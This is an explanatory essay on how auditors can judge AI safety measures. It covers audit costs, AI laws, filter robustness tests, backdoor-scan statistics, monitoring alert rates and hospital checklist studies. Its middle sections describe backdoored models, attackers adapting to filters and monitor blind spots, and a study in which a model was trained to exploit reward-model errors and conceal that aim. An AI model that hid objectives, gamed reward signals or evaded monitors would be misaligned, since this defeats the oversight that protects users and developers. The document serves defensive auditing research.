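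The researchers based these recommendations on their own judgement about costs and stakes, and they say they don't aim to settle which level each company needs. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, which would probably get more business if companies followed the advice. Even so, an auditor with less access than they describe probably couldn't justify a strong conclusion about a whole company.

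### Cost, secrecy and who pays

Better evidence is expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue, but a small firm that adapts language models for banks could not afford one. The small firm's auditor could reserve the most expensive tests for the measures whose failure would do the most harm, and accept logs or policies for the rest. The firm's low scores on those other measures would be accurate, as long as readers understood that they might reflect a lack of money rather than care.

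Companies also have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions from other sensitive industries, such as having reviewers read documents on site, recording which files they open and dividing the most sensitive work among several people. Software may eventually help too. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on a system that prevents the tester from copying the model and the company from seeing the tests. So far they have tried it only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

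A company's need for secrecy is a better reason to withhold evidence from the public than from an auditor. The company could publish the level each measure reached and keep the logs private. If it won't show the logs even to an auditor and gives no adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

A shortage of qualified auditors may be harder to overcome. According to Homewood and colleagues, the big accounting firms know how to review compliance but know little about frontier AI, while specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite problem. Combining them is the obvious solution, but it may then be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but would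 let other experts who own shares contribute if they disclosed their interest. If companies need many more audits very soon, they may end up with less competent auditors.

Even a competent auditor may hesitate to criticise a company that pays her. Brundage and colleagues want fees that don't depend on the result, but they recognise that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope to be rehired. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees. There are so few frontier AI companies that a specialist auditor could easily get more than that from one of them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want researchers to find other ways of paying for audits, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the company to pay.

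Grading the evidence doesn't remove this conflict of interest, because a friendly auditor could award higher grades, but it may make her easier to catch. Another auditor can repeat a test with planted backdoors and compare the results, which she can't do with an opinion that a company's approach is "robust". Repeating the test is easier if the first auditor recorded her method and, before starting, wrote down what would count as a pass.

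The most serious objection is that for many measures, nobody agrees on what counts as effective. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors of frontier AI lack criteria that are both generally accepted and sufficiently detailed. A tester can count the backdoors a scanner catches, but it is much less clear how to measure the effect of a whistleblower hotline. A hotline might receive no calls because nothing is wrong or because staff are afraid to use it.

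The auditor could leave such measures at the "operating over a period" level and say that nobody has shown whether they work. That is honest, but measures that are easy to test can then earn 4 points while the others can earn only 3, which would encourage the drift towards easily audited work that Power described. If she instead gave full marks for the best evidence anyone could obtain about a hotline, readers couldn't tell from the score how little that evidence shows. She can reduce the problem by reporting the two kinds of measure separately, but the ladder can't solve it by itself.

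### What the law requires

Legislators have faced a similar choice between asking for documents, asking companies to keep their promises and asking for evidence of results. The main European and American rules that bear on documented safety measures combine the three in different ways:

| Rules | Documentation | Following the company's own plan | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documents and logs | A quality management system that the company has to maintain | Tests against thresholds that the company sets |
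| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | A safety framework and a report on each model | The company's own assessment of whether it followed the framework | The company's own assessment of whether the framework is adequate, plus outside tests in many cases |
| California, SB 53 | A published safety framework | A legal duty to follow the framework, with no compulsory audit | No minimum standard |
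| Illinois, SB 315 | A published safety framework from 2028 | A legal duty to follow the framework, with an annual independent audit | No minimum standard |

Under the EU's AI Act, a system that assesses people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, while one that only drafts a bank's letters probably doesn't. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) examined the original proposal and called for stronger safeguards where providers assess themselves, and for verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts. The final Act of 2024 still lets most providers of high-risk systems carry out their own assessments.

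Providers also have to monitor how a high-risk system performs after they sell it, which could produce evidence about outcomes that no assessment before the sale can provide. That evidence will arrive later than legislators first planned. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

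The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show they are meeting their duties under the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers only the most capable models, signatories assess both whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, the two questions that Homewood and colleagues separate. With some exceptions, they must also have outside evaluators test their models. The Code goes further than the American laws towards checking whether safety measures work, but companies still make many of the judgements themselves.

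California's SB 53 was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. But the law doesn't require independent checks that developers follow their frameworks.

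Illinois added that check when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to have a framework and the annual audits begin in January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this leaves about a year and a half from passage to build the necessary expertise.

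The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must let her read unredacted versions of its published documents, but may require her to do so on site. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so she may still worry about losing a client.

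The framework also has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work. If the developer promises such tests, the auditor can check that they took place. But the Illinois General Assembly did not set a minimum level of effectiveness for the safeguards, and the auditor doesn't have to judge whether they are good enough. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, Illinois requires a compliance review with some attention to internal controls, not an adequacy review. A developer could pass every year with a modest plan, though it risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation of that plan and $3 million for later ones.

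Congress could still change what the states may require. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal law. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the sponsors released an outline in November that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill. Under that outline, the Illinois audits could continue if they were stricter than what Congress required.

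## What robustness tests, backdoor checks and monitoring can show

An auditor working under the Illinois law can confirm that a developer ran the safety tests it promised. The conclusions she can draw about the system depend on what those tests could detect, but a score that only records whether each measure is present leaves that out. The missing details differ between robustness tests, backdoor checks and monitoring, but a developer could record them in a line or two for each.

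### Robustness testing

Suppose the developer of the bank's letter-writing model has added a filter to stop people from extracting customers' account details, and has tested it with hostile inputs. The checklist entry "robustness testing: yes" records only that somebody tried some inputs. To interpret the result, the auditor needs to know what kind of attacker the testers imitated, how hard they tried, and whether they tried to get round the filter.

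The threat model is the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. A customer typing into a web form has far fewer options than an employee who can change the model's instructions, or a thief who has a copy of the model. If the testers imitated only customers, a good result is no evidence that the system can resist employees or thieves.

The test budget is the amount of effort the testers spent, such as the number of attempts they made at each request. Suppose each attempt to get past the filter has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

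1 − 0.99ᵏ

If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. The developer could accurately report the 99% block rate even though an attacker who tried 100 times would probably get through. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker may learn from each failure, which makes the filter weaker than these figures suggest, or the filter may block every version of a request for the same reason, which makes it stronger. An auditor therefore can't tell from the block rate alone how well the filter would withstand a persistent attacker. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that auditors state the time and resources they used and, if money or time ran short, limit their conclusions to what they tested.

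The testers may also have ignored how the filter works. If they used a fixed list of prompts written before the filter existed, they measured how well it works against people who don't know about it. Real attackers can study a filter and adapt to it. Researchers have repeatedly found that defences which did well in their inventors' tests failed when other people retested them. The auditor should therefore ask whether the testers knew how the filter worked and had time to design inputs against it, because a 98% block rate is much better evidence if they did.

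Even a demanding test measures the whole system, so it may not show what the filter contributed. If 3% of hostile requests succeed with the filter on, the filter could be excellent or useless, depending on how many succeed with it off. Of the 44 requirements that Owotogbe and colleagues propose for robustness audits, three address this point, covering changes to the training data, changes to the training method, and measures that act on a model's outputs, such as the bank's filter. For each, the auditor should assess whether the measure improves robustness under the conditions she is examining. For measures that act on outputs, this means comparing the system's behaviour before and after the developer adds them.

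The auditor should also check what the safety measure made worse. A filter that blocked every letter would prevent leaks of account numbers, but it would be useless to the bank. Owotogbe and colleagues list accuracy, fairness, privacy and cost among the properties that can get worse when a developer improves robustness, and want auditors to compare these before and after the change too.

The researchers drew their requirements from 74 studies and then asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The requirements about the training data and the training method seem to have had weaker wording in the survey, which said only that an audit "should apply" measures to them. 77% of practitioners agreed with the first and 73% with the second. The requirement about outputs already covered whether the measures were effective, and 83% agreed with it. These differences are small and may have other causes, but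 practitioners also stressed in their comments that having a measure doesn't establish robustness. The final wording covers the effect of the measures in all three requirements.

This is evidence of what practitioners think, and about four in five of them had no more than three years' experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits.

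### What a clean backdoor scan is worth

Some backdoor scanners try to reconstruct a trigger that someone may have planted in a model. Others look for unusual patterns in the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. A checklist entry without details records that the developer ran a scan and perhaps that the scan found nothing.

How reassuring that is depends on the scanner's detection power, on its false-alarm rate (the share of clean models that it flags), and on how likely a backdoor was before the scan. Suppose that 5% of models like the bank's contain a backdoor and that the scanner flags 5% of clean models. Of 10,000 such models, 500 have a backdoor and 9,500 don't. The scanner correctly passes 9,025 of the clean ones. If its detection power is 60%, it also passes 200 models that have a backdoor, so the probability that a model with a clean result has one is:

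200 ÷ (200 + 9,025) ≈ 2.2%

If its detection power is only 10%, it passes 450 models that have a backdoor:

450 ÷ (450 + 9,025) ≈ 4.7%

This calculation is an example of Bayes' rule. With a prior probability p, detection power d and false-alarm rate f, the general form is:

P(backdoor after a clean result) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table gives the results for four scanners, all with the same 5% prior and 5% false-alarm rate:

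| Detection power | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 49% |
| 60% | 2.2% | 39% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 10% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5% |

All four scanners earn the same points under a presence-based score. The scanner in the bottom row flags models with a backdoor no more often than clean ones, so its alarms don't help identify backdoors. About half the alarms from even the best scanner are false, so the developer also needs a way to investigate them.

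Repeating a scan with the same scanner may add very little, because a scanner that misses a particular backdoor in January will probably miss it again in February. A log of twelve clean monthly scans is good evidence that the developer is diligent, but not much better evidence about the model than one scan. Using a different scanner can add more. If two scanners each catch 60% of backdoors and miss them independently, two clean results lower the probability of a backdoor to about 0.9%.

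The figures in the table are invented, and nobody knows how common backdoors are. But researchers have measured how well some real scanners detect them, and the results vary greatly with the kind of backdoor. *TokenScanner* (2026) presents a scanner for LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt an image generator to a new style or subject. Across seven attack settings, the scanner caught 96.6% of the add-ons with backdoors and flagged 11.0% of the clean ones. If the prior probability of a backdoor were 5%, a clean result would lower it to about 0.2%, but about two-thirds of the scanner's alarms would be false.

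The researchers also tested an existing method, GrainPS, using prompts that contained the real trigger. It caught 60% of the backdoors on average, but the rate ranged from 94% in one setting to 3% in another. It also flagged 18% of the clean add-ons. An auditor who saw only the average would not know that, in its worst setting, GrainPS was more likely to flag a clean add-on than one with a backdoor. A clean result in that setting would slightly raise the probability that this kind of backdoor was present.

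A scanner may also miss a compromised model because it looks for the wrong thing. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a retest of a publicly released scanner that reconstructs triggers in language models. The scanner detected two models with explicit triggers, but it failed to extract the trigger from two others whose backdoors worked every time. It also flagged none of 18 models that had been trained on poisoned data to produce biased content without any trigger. The typical poisoned model got a slightly lower suspicion score than the typical clean one.

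Strictly speaking, those 18 models had no backdoor, so the scanner's makers can fairly say it wasn't designed for them. The scanner also extracted fragments of the biased content from all 18, which a person reading its output might have noticed. But a buyer who sees "backdoor scan: clean" may well take it to mean the model has no hidden bad behaviour, and this scanner can't support that conclusion.

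False-alarm rates can be just as unreliable. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines a detection method whose published false-alarm rate came entirely from models trained in one way. When the researchers tested it on six clean models, including some trained differently, it flagged two. After they adjusted the method, it flagged none of the six and still caught every model with a backdoor in that test. This is an improvement, but six models are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is low. A method that flagged 39% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the six.

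Backdoor checks also have theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by querying the model. For certain simple training methods, the backdoor stays undetectable even to a tester who has the model's weights and training data.

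Some backdoors may still be detectable. Many attackers can corrupt only some of a model's training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned data, a defender can reconstruct the rule that triggers it. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. An auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists won't have those examples, which usually come from red teaming or incident investigations. Kaneko also points out that reconstructing a backdoor's rule is a different problem from detecting the backdoor.

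Because scans have these limits, the auditor should also find out where the model came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a company training a model for someone else could prove that it followed the agreed procedure, including in its choice of random numbers. This would take considerably more computing than ordinary training, and it works best when the company supplies only computing power. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government programme on backdoors, describes detection as a difficult problem that needs more research and calls for defences at every stage of the supply chain. A reliable record of who trained the model and on what data might be more useful to the bank than another clean scan.

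### Planting faults to measure detection

An auditor can learn a scanner's detection power from a test with planted backdoors, like the one at the top of the evidence ladder. The testers should also get some untouched copies of the model, without being told which are untouched. The share of untouched copies they flag is an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

The same idea can test human auditors. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how one group of researchers gave a model a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover it. The objective concerned reward models, which imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit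 47 of them. The model then began to exploit others too, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

The teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. Three of the four teams had a sample of the model's training data. After a period of open investigation, the researchers showed each team one example of the odd behaviour and asked for an explanation and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with the data succeeded and the fourth failed. In the best-performing team, one researcher found the crucial data in 90 minutes.

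An entry such as "independent audit: no hidden objective found" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states what the auditors had access to. But the exercise gives only a rough idea of how often auditors would find a hidden objective. If the four teams are treated as a random sample, three successes are consistent with a success rate from 19% to 99%. The teams also had advantages that a real auditor might lack. They knew there was a fault, they saw an example of it, and a small part of the training data explained it completely. Anthropic warns that real cases may not include such data and recommends against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The exercise didn't include a model without a hidden objective, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have reported one that didn't exist.

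A larger test has since shown how much the result depends on the way the fault got into the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted the behaviours by training the models on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

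The auditor, itself an AI system, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The success rate, averaged over the tools the auditor used, was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same hidden behaviours, so the difference came from the training methods. If such an audit had a 5% false-alarm rate, and 5% of models had a hidden fault, finding nothing would lower the probability of a fault to 2.6% for the easy group and 4.1% for the hard one. The real false-alarm rate is unknown, because every model in the test had a planted behaviour.

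The choice of tool also mattered, and more information sometimes made the results worse. In 60 of 64 attempts, the AI auditor identified models that put animal welfare ahead of helping the user when it had only ordinary chat. It succeeded in only 37 when it could also read summaries of conversations from an automated testing tool. For models that deferred to mistaken users, similar summaries raised the number of successful attempts from 17 to 41. A developer that reports using a well-known auditing tool has therefore not shown that the tool helped.

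Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal workings, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Testers can plant only the faults they think of. A scanner that misses most planted backdoors is probably weak, but one that finds most of them may still do badly against an inventive attacker. The auditor can reduce this problem by asking for several kinds of planted fault and separate results on each, since an average could hide a failure like that of GrainPS.

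### Monitoring

Monitoring can find problems that testers did not anticipate, because it examines how people use a system in practice. A checklist entry such as "live monitoring with alerts" records that monitoring software is running and can raise an alarm. How useful the monitoring is depends on the share of interactions it examines, its detection and false-alarm rates, and the number of alerts that staff can review.

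Suppose a system has one million interactions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor examines all of them, detects 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 8 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, or 1,008 in total. If staff have time to review 200 of these and choose them at random, the number of harmful interactions they see is, on average:

8 × 200 ÷ 1,008 ≈ 1.6

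The monitor's detection rate is 80%, but only 16% of harmful interactions reach a person who could act on them. On about one day in six, staff see none of them.

The next table shows what happens if the company changes one or two of these numbers:

| Change | Alerts per day | Harmful interactions that staff see, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,008 | 1.6 |
| Detection rate rises to 95% | about 1,010 | 1.9 |
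| Staff review 400 alerts | 1,008 | 3.2 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 108 | 8.0 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, but detection rate falls to 60% | 106 | 6.0 |

A much more sensitive monitor makes hardly any difference, because the staff already get more alerts than they can review. They would find almost four times as many harmful interactions with a less sensitive monitor that raises fewer false alarms. Ranking the alerts so that staff review the most serious ones first could also help. Every row in the table would get full marks on a scale that rewards live monitoring with alerts.

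Monitoring can detect harm only in the interactions it covers. If three of the ten harmful interactions fall outside its coverage, for instance because some customers run the model on their own computers, staff can find at most seven. People who intend to misuse a system have good reason to look for these gaps, so an auditor should ask which uses the monitor leaves out as well as what percentage of interactions it covers.

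The company also has to measure its detection rate. In the example, the monitor misses two harmful interactions a day among roughly 999,000 that it doesn't flag. Staff checking those at random would have to read about half a million, on average, to find one. Planting harmful interactions takes much less work. If staff insert 100 and the monitor flags 80, the true detection rate for interactions of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%.

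This estimate won't stay accurate indefinitely. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that monitoring is a statistical problem, because the company has to use incomplete and changing data to estimate how often a system breaks a rule. Users change their behaviour, sometimes in response to the system itself. The company may also find out late, or never, whether an output broke a rule. The bank, for example, might discover that a letter contained another customer's details only when someone complains weeks later. Failure rates can also differ greatly between groups of users, so the overall rate may be low even if the rate among, say, teachers or programmers is high.

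People may even disagree about what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants because it wrongly rated them as high-risk more often. Its developer, using the same data, replied that the tool was fair by another standard, calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. A company that reports "no fairness violations detected" could be right by one standard and wrong by the other, so its entry should state the definition it used.

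Finally, someone has to act on what the staff find. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes should lead to an investigation or a new assessment, and checking automated alerts before treating them as evidence that a system has become less robust. The auditor could pick a few real alerts from the past year and ask what happened after each. If a reviewer confirmed a problem in March and nobody changed anything until June, the monitoring did little to protect anyone during those months.

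### A few extra fields

A developer could fit most of this information into a short entry. The bank's auditor might ask for entries like these, in which all the details are invented:

| Measure | Bare entry | Informative entry | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness testing | Done | Version 4.2. Testers knew how the filter worked but didn't have the weights. They made up to 100 attempts at each of 500 requests. 3% of requests succeeded with the filter on and 12% with it off. | How more skilled or more persistent attackers would do |
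| Backdoor check | Scan found nothing | Version 4.2, with full access to the weights. In a blind test, the scanner caught 11 of 12 backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase and 1 of 8 of other kinds. It flagged 1 of 20 clean models. | Whether the model has a kind of backdoor that nobody planted in the test |
| Monitoring | Live, with alerts | All customer interactions. The monitor flagged 80 of 100 planted harmful ones and raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. Staff review 200 alerts within 24 hours. | How much harm takes a form that nobody planted or defined |

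With entries like these, the auditor could place each measure on the evidence ladder and give a reason. She could see that the scanner in the table caught 12 of 20 planted backdoors but is nearly useless against any trigger except a fixed phrase. She could also see that the company should reduce the monitor's false alarms before trying to make it more sensitive.

Published evaluations often lack this kind of context. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored how fully 20 reports on leading AI systems covered various subjects, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it. They averaged only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources, although access may have decided who succeeded in Anthropic's exercise. They averaged 0.15 on integrity, which covers how the evaluators were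 chosen and paid.

Staufer and colleagues scored only the reporting, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed the evaluation could get full marks for its section on review. That is reasonable in a study of transparency, but an auditor also has to judge the results.

Good entries for separate measures also don't show how well the measures work together. The filter in the table lets through 3% of hostile requests, and the monitor misses 20% of harmful interactions. If the two fail independently, 0.6% of hostile requests get past both. But a request worded cleverly enough to get past the filter may get past the monitor for the same reason, and the figure could then be as high as 3%. To find out, the developer would have to test the filter and the monitor together.

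## Whether documented measures go with fewer failures

Even if the developer tested the filter and the monitor together, the bank wouldn't know how many letters would go wrong once the system is in use. To learn whether developers that document more measures have fewer failures, researchers have to count failures across many developers or over a long period. They have done this kind of work in hospitals, which keep records of deaths and complications and know how many patients they treated.

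### A checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The surgical team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Each time, its members confirm aloud that they have taken steps such as checking the patient's identity, giving antibiotics within the past hour or counting the sponges.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Complications became less common at every hospital, but the change was statistically significant at only three.

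The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist. The researchers decided against randomly assigning the checklist to operating rooms because staff in the other rooms would probably have picked up the same habits. They kept the study under a year to limit the effect of slower trends in surgery. They couldn't separate the checklist's effect from the Hawthorne effect, in which people do better work because they know somebody is observing them. Having a data collector in the room made no difference to the result, but the teams knew about the study either way.

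Haynes and colleagues also told each hospital's local investigator which weaknesses the first round of data had revealed, and staff learned to use the checklist through lectures, written materials or direct guidance. The improvement therefore reflects the whole programme, and the checklist alone might not produce the same result at another hospital.

The researchers also recorded how often staff carried out six of the safety steps, including giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The table shows the share of patients who received all six and the share who had complications:

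| Hospital | All six steps, before | All six steps, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
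| All | 34.2% | 56.7% | 11.0% | 7.0% |

Hospital 5 would have scored zero both times in an audit that gave points only for completing all six steps, yet its complication rate fell by about three-quarters, the largest improvement of the eight hospitals. Its staff had started giving antibiotics on time to 96% of patients, up from 30%, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. That one step probably accounts for much of the improvement.

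Hospital 1 already carried out nearly all the steps, but its complications still fell by about 40% after it adopted the checklist. The cause could be chance, the Hawthorne effect, or the team introductions and briefings that came with the checklist, which the researchers couldn't measure. In this group, a count of completed steps would have been a poor guide to which patients benefited, but eight hospitals are too few to establish how completed steps relate to complications.

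### Compulsory checklists in Ontario

After the 2009 study, hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. From July 2010, the health ministry in Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to report the percentage of operations in which they used a checklist, and it published the figures. A coordinator at each hospital, often a nurse, usually decided whether a team had completed the checklist. The published percentage was close to a presence-based score because it recorded whether teams had used the checklist, not how well they had used it.

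*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared a three-month period before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with a three-month period afterwards. There were 109,341 operations in the first period and 106,370 in the second. After adjusting for differences such as the patients' age and health, the risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting a checklist, and three had significantly more.

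This study was also a before-and-after comparison without a control group. Urbach and colleagues counted complications from administrative records, which is less reliable than following each patient. But deaths are much harder to miss, and they didn't fall significantly either.

A result that isn't statistically significant can still be compatible with a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the central estimate is right, the risk fell by 0.06 percentage points, or about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 patients in the second period. That would be well worth the few minutes a checklist takes. But the interval excludes a reduction anywhere near as large as the one in the eight hospitals, where deaths fell by nearly half.

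### Why the two studies disagree

Ontario's teams may not have used the checklist properly. Hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and in at least 98% after that. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient safety researcher who wrote an editorial accompanying the study, doubted such figures. Urbach and colleagues report that teams at a Dutch hospital fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed every item. Some of that difference probably arises because teams may skip items in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

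A rough calculation shows how much poor use could explain. Suppose that a fully completed checklist cuts complications by 36%, the average in the 2009 study, and that a partly completed one does nothing. If teams complete it in a share q of operations, then:

overall reduction = 36% × q

The confidence interval for complications in Ontario extends to a reduction of about 10%. Poor use could therefore explain the whole gap only if teams completed the checklist in at most about 28% of operations (10 ÷ 36) while their hospitals reported 98% or more. At the Dutch hospital's rate of 39%, complications would have fallen by 14%, which is outside the interval. Completion below 28% is possible, but it seems more likely that the checklist also did less good in Ontario than in the eight hospitals.

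The Ontario study might have missed a benefit from surgical checklists because many of its patients had less to gain. About 61% had operations that didn't require a hospital stay, compared with about 10% in the earlier study, and a fifth of the operations were on the eyes. But Urbach and colleagues also found no significant fall in deaths among emergency patients or those who stayed in hospital.

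Training may matter more. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals used some special or educational programme, but the ministry didn't require formal team training. Apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that found large benefits either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists covering care from before the operation until the patient went home.

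The earlier research may also have exaggerated the benefit. When thousands of hospitals adopt a checklist, some will improve by chance, and researchers are more likely to publish those results than disappointing ones. Urbach and colleagues largely avoided this problem by including almost every surgical hospital in the province.

The Ontario figures were also too similar across hospitals to identify the ones with fewer complications, however useful the checklist itself was. In the first half of 2013, almost all of the 97 large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations.

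### Accredited hospitals

The checklist studies concern one particular measure, while hospital accreditation is closer to an audit of a whole company, because inspectors visit a hospital and decide whether it meets a long list of standards. US hospitals that want payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, can either pay a private organisation to accredit them or have a state agency inspect them.

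Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using records of 4.2 million admissions from 2014. Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones. This difference (P = 0.03) was not statistically significant by the researchers' threshold of 0.0125, which they set stricter than usual because they were testing four main results. For six types of surgery, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups.

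Accredited hospitals did slightly better on readmissions, one of the other main results. After treatment for the medical conditions, 22.4% of their patients were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 23.2% at state-inspected hospitals. But patients rated accredited hospitals slightly lower, at 3.2 stars out of five compared with 3.4.

Lam and colleagues conclude that hospital accreditation has no meaningful association with mortality. This may be slightly too strong, because a real difference of 0.4 percentage points would mean one fewer death for every 250 patients. But richer hospitals may be more likely to choose accreditation, which would make accreditation look more effective than it is.

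The two groups of hospitals were also very different. Most of the state-inspected hospitals were in rural areas, and about 93% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of the accredited ones. The researchers adjusted for size, location and the patients' illnesses, but such adjustments rarely remove every difference. Both groups were inspected, so the study compares two kinds of oversight and can't show what would happen to a hospital that nobody inspected.

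In a column for the American College of Surgeons, the surgeon Pellegrini (2019) objected that researchers should study the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. He cited a count of 170 published articles with statistical analyses, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification, 22 were neutral, 9 had mixed results and 4 were negative.

This objection is fair if the outcome is something patients care about, such as infections. It is much weaker if the outcome is a procedure that inspectors check, because a good result may show only that hospitals do what inspectors look for. Lam and colleagues say that much of the earlier research on hospital accreditation used the second kind of outcome. Counting articles also gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one.

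The 2021 review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* includes 24 studies of what happened to patients. Of these, 15 found positive effects, 5 found no effect, and no study found a negative effect overall. These results are more encouraging than the American comparison, but the studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality covered only two schemes, one American and one Danish.

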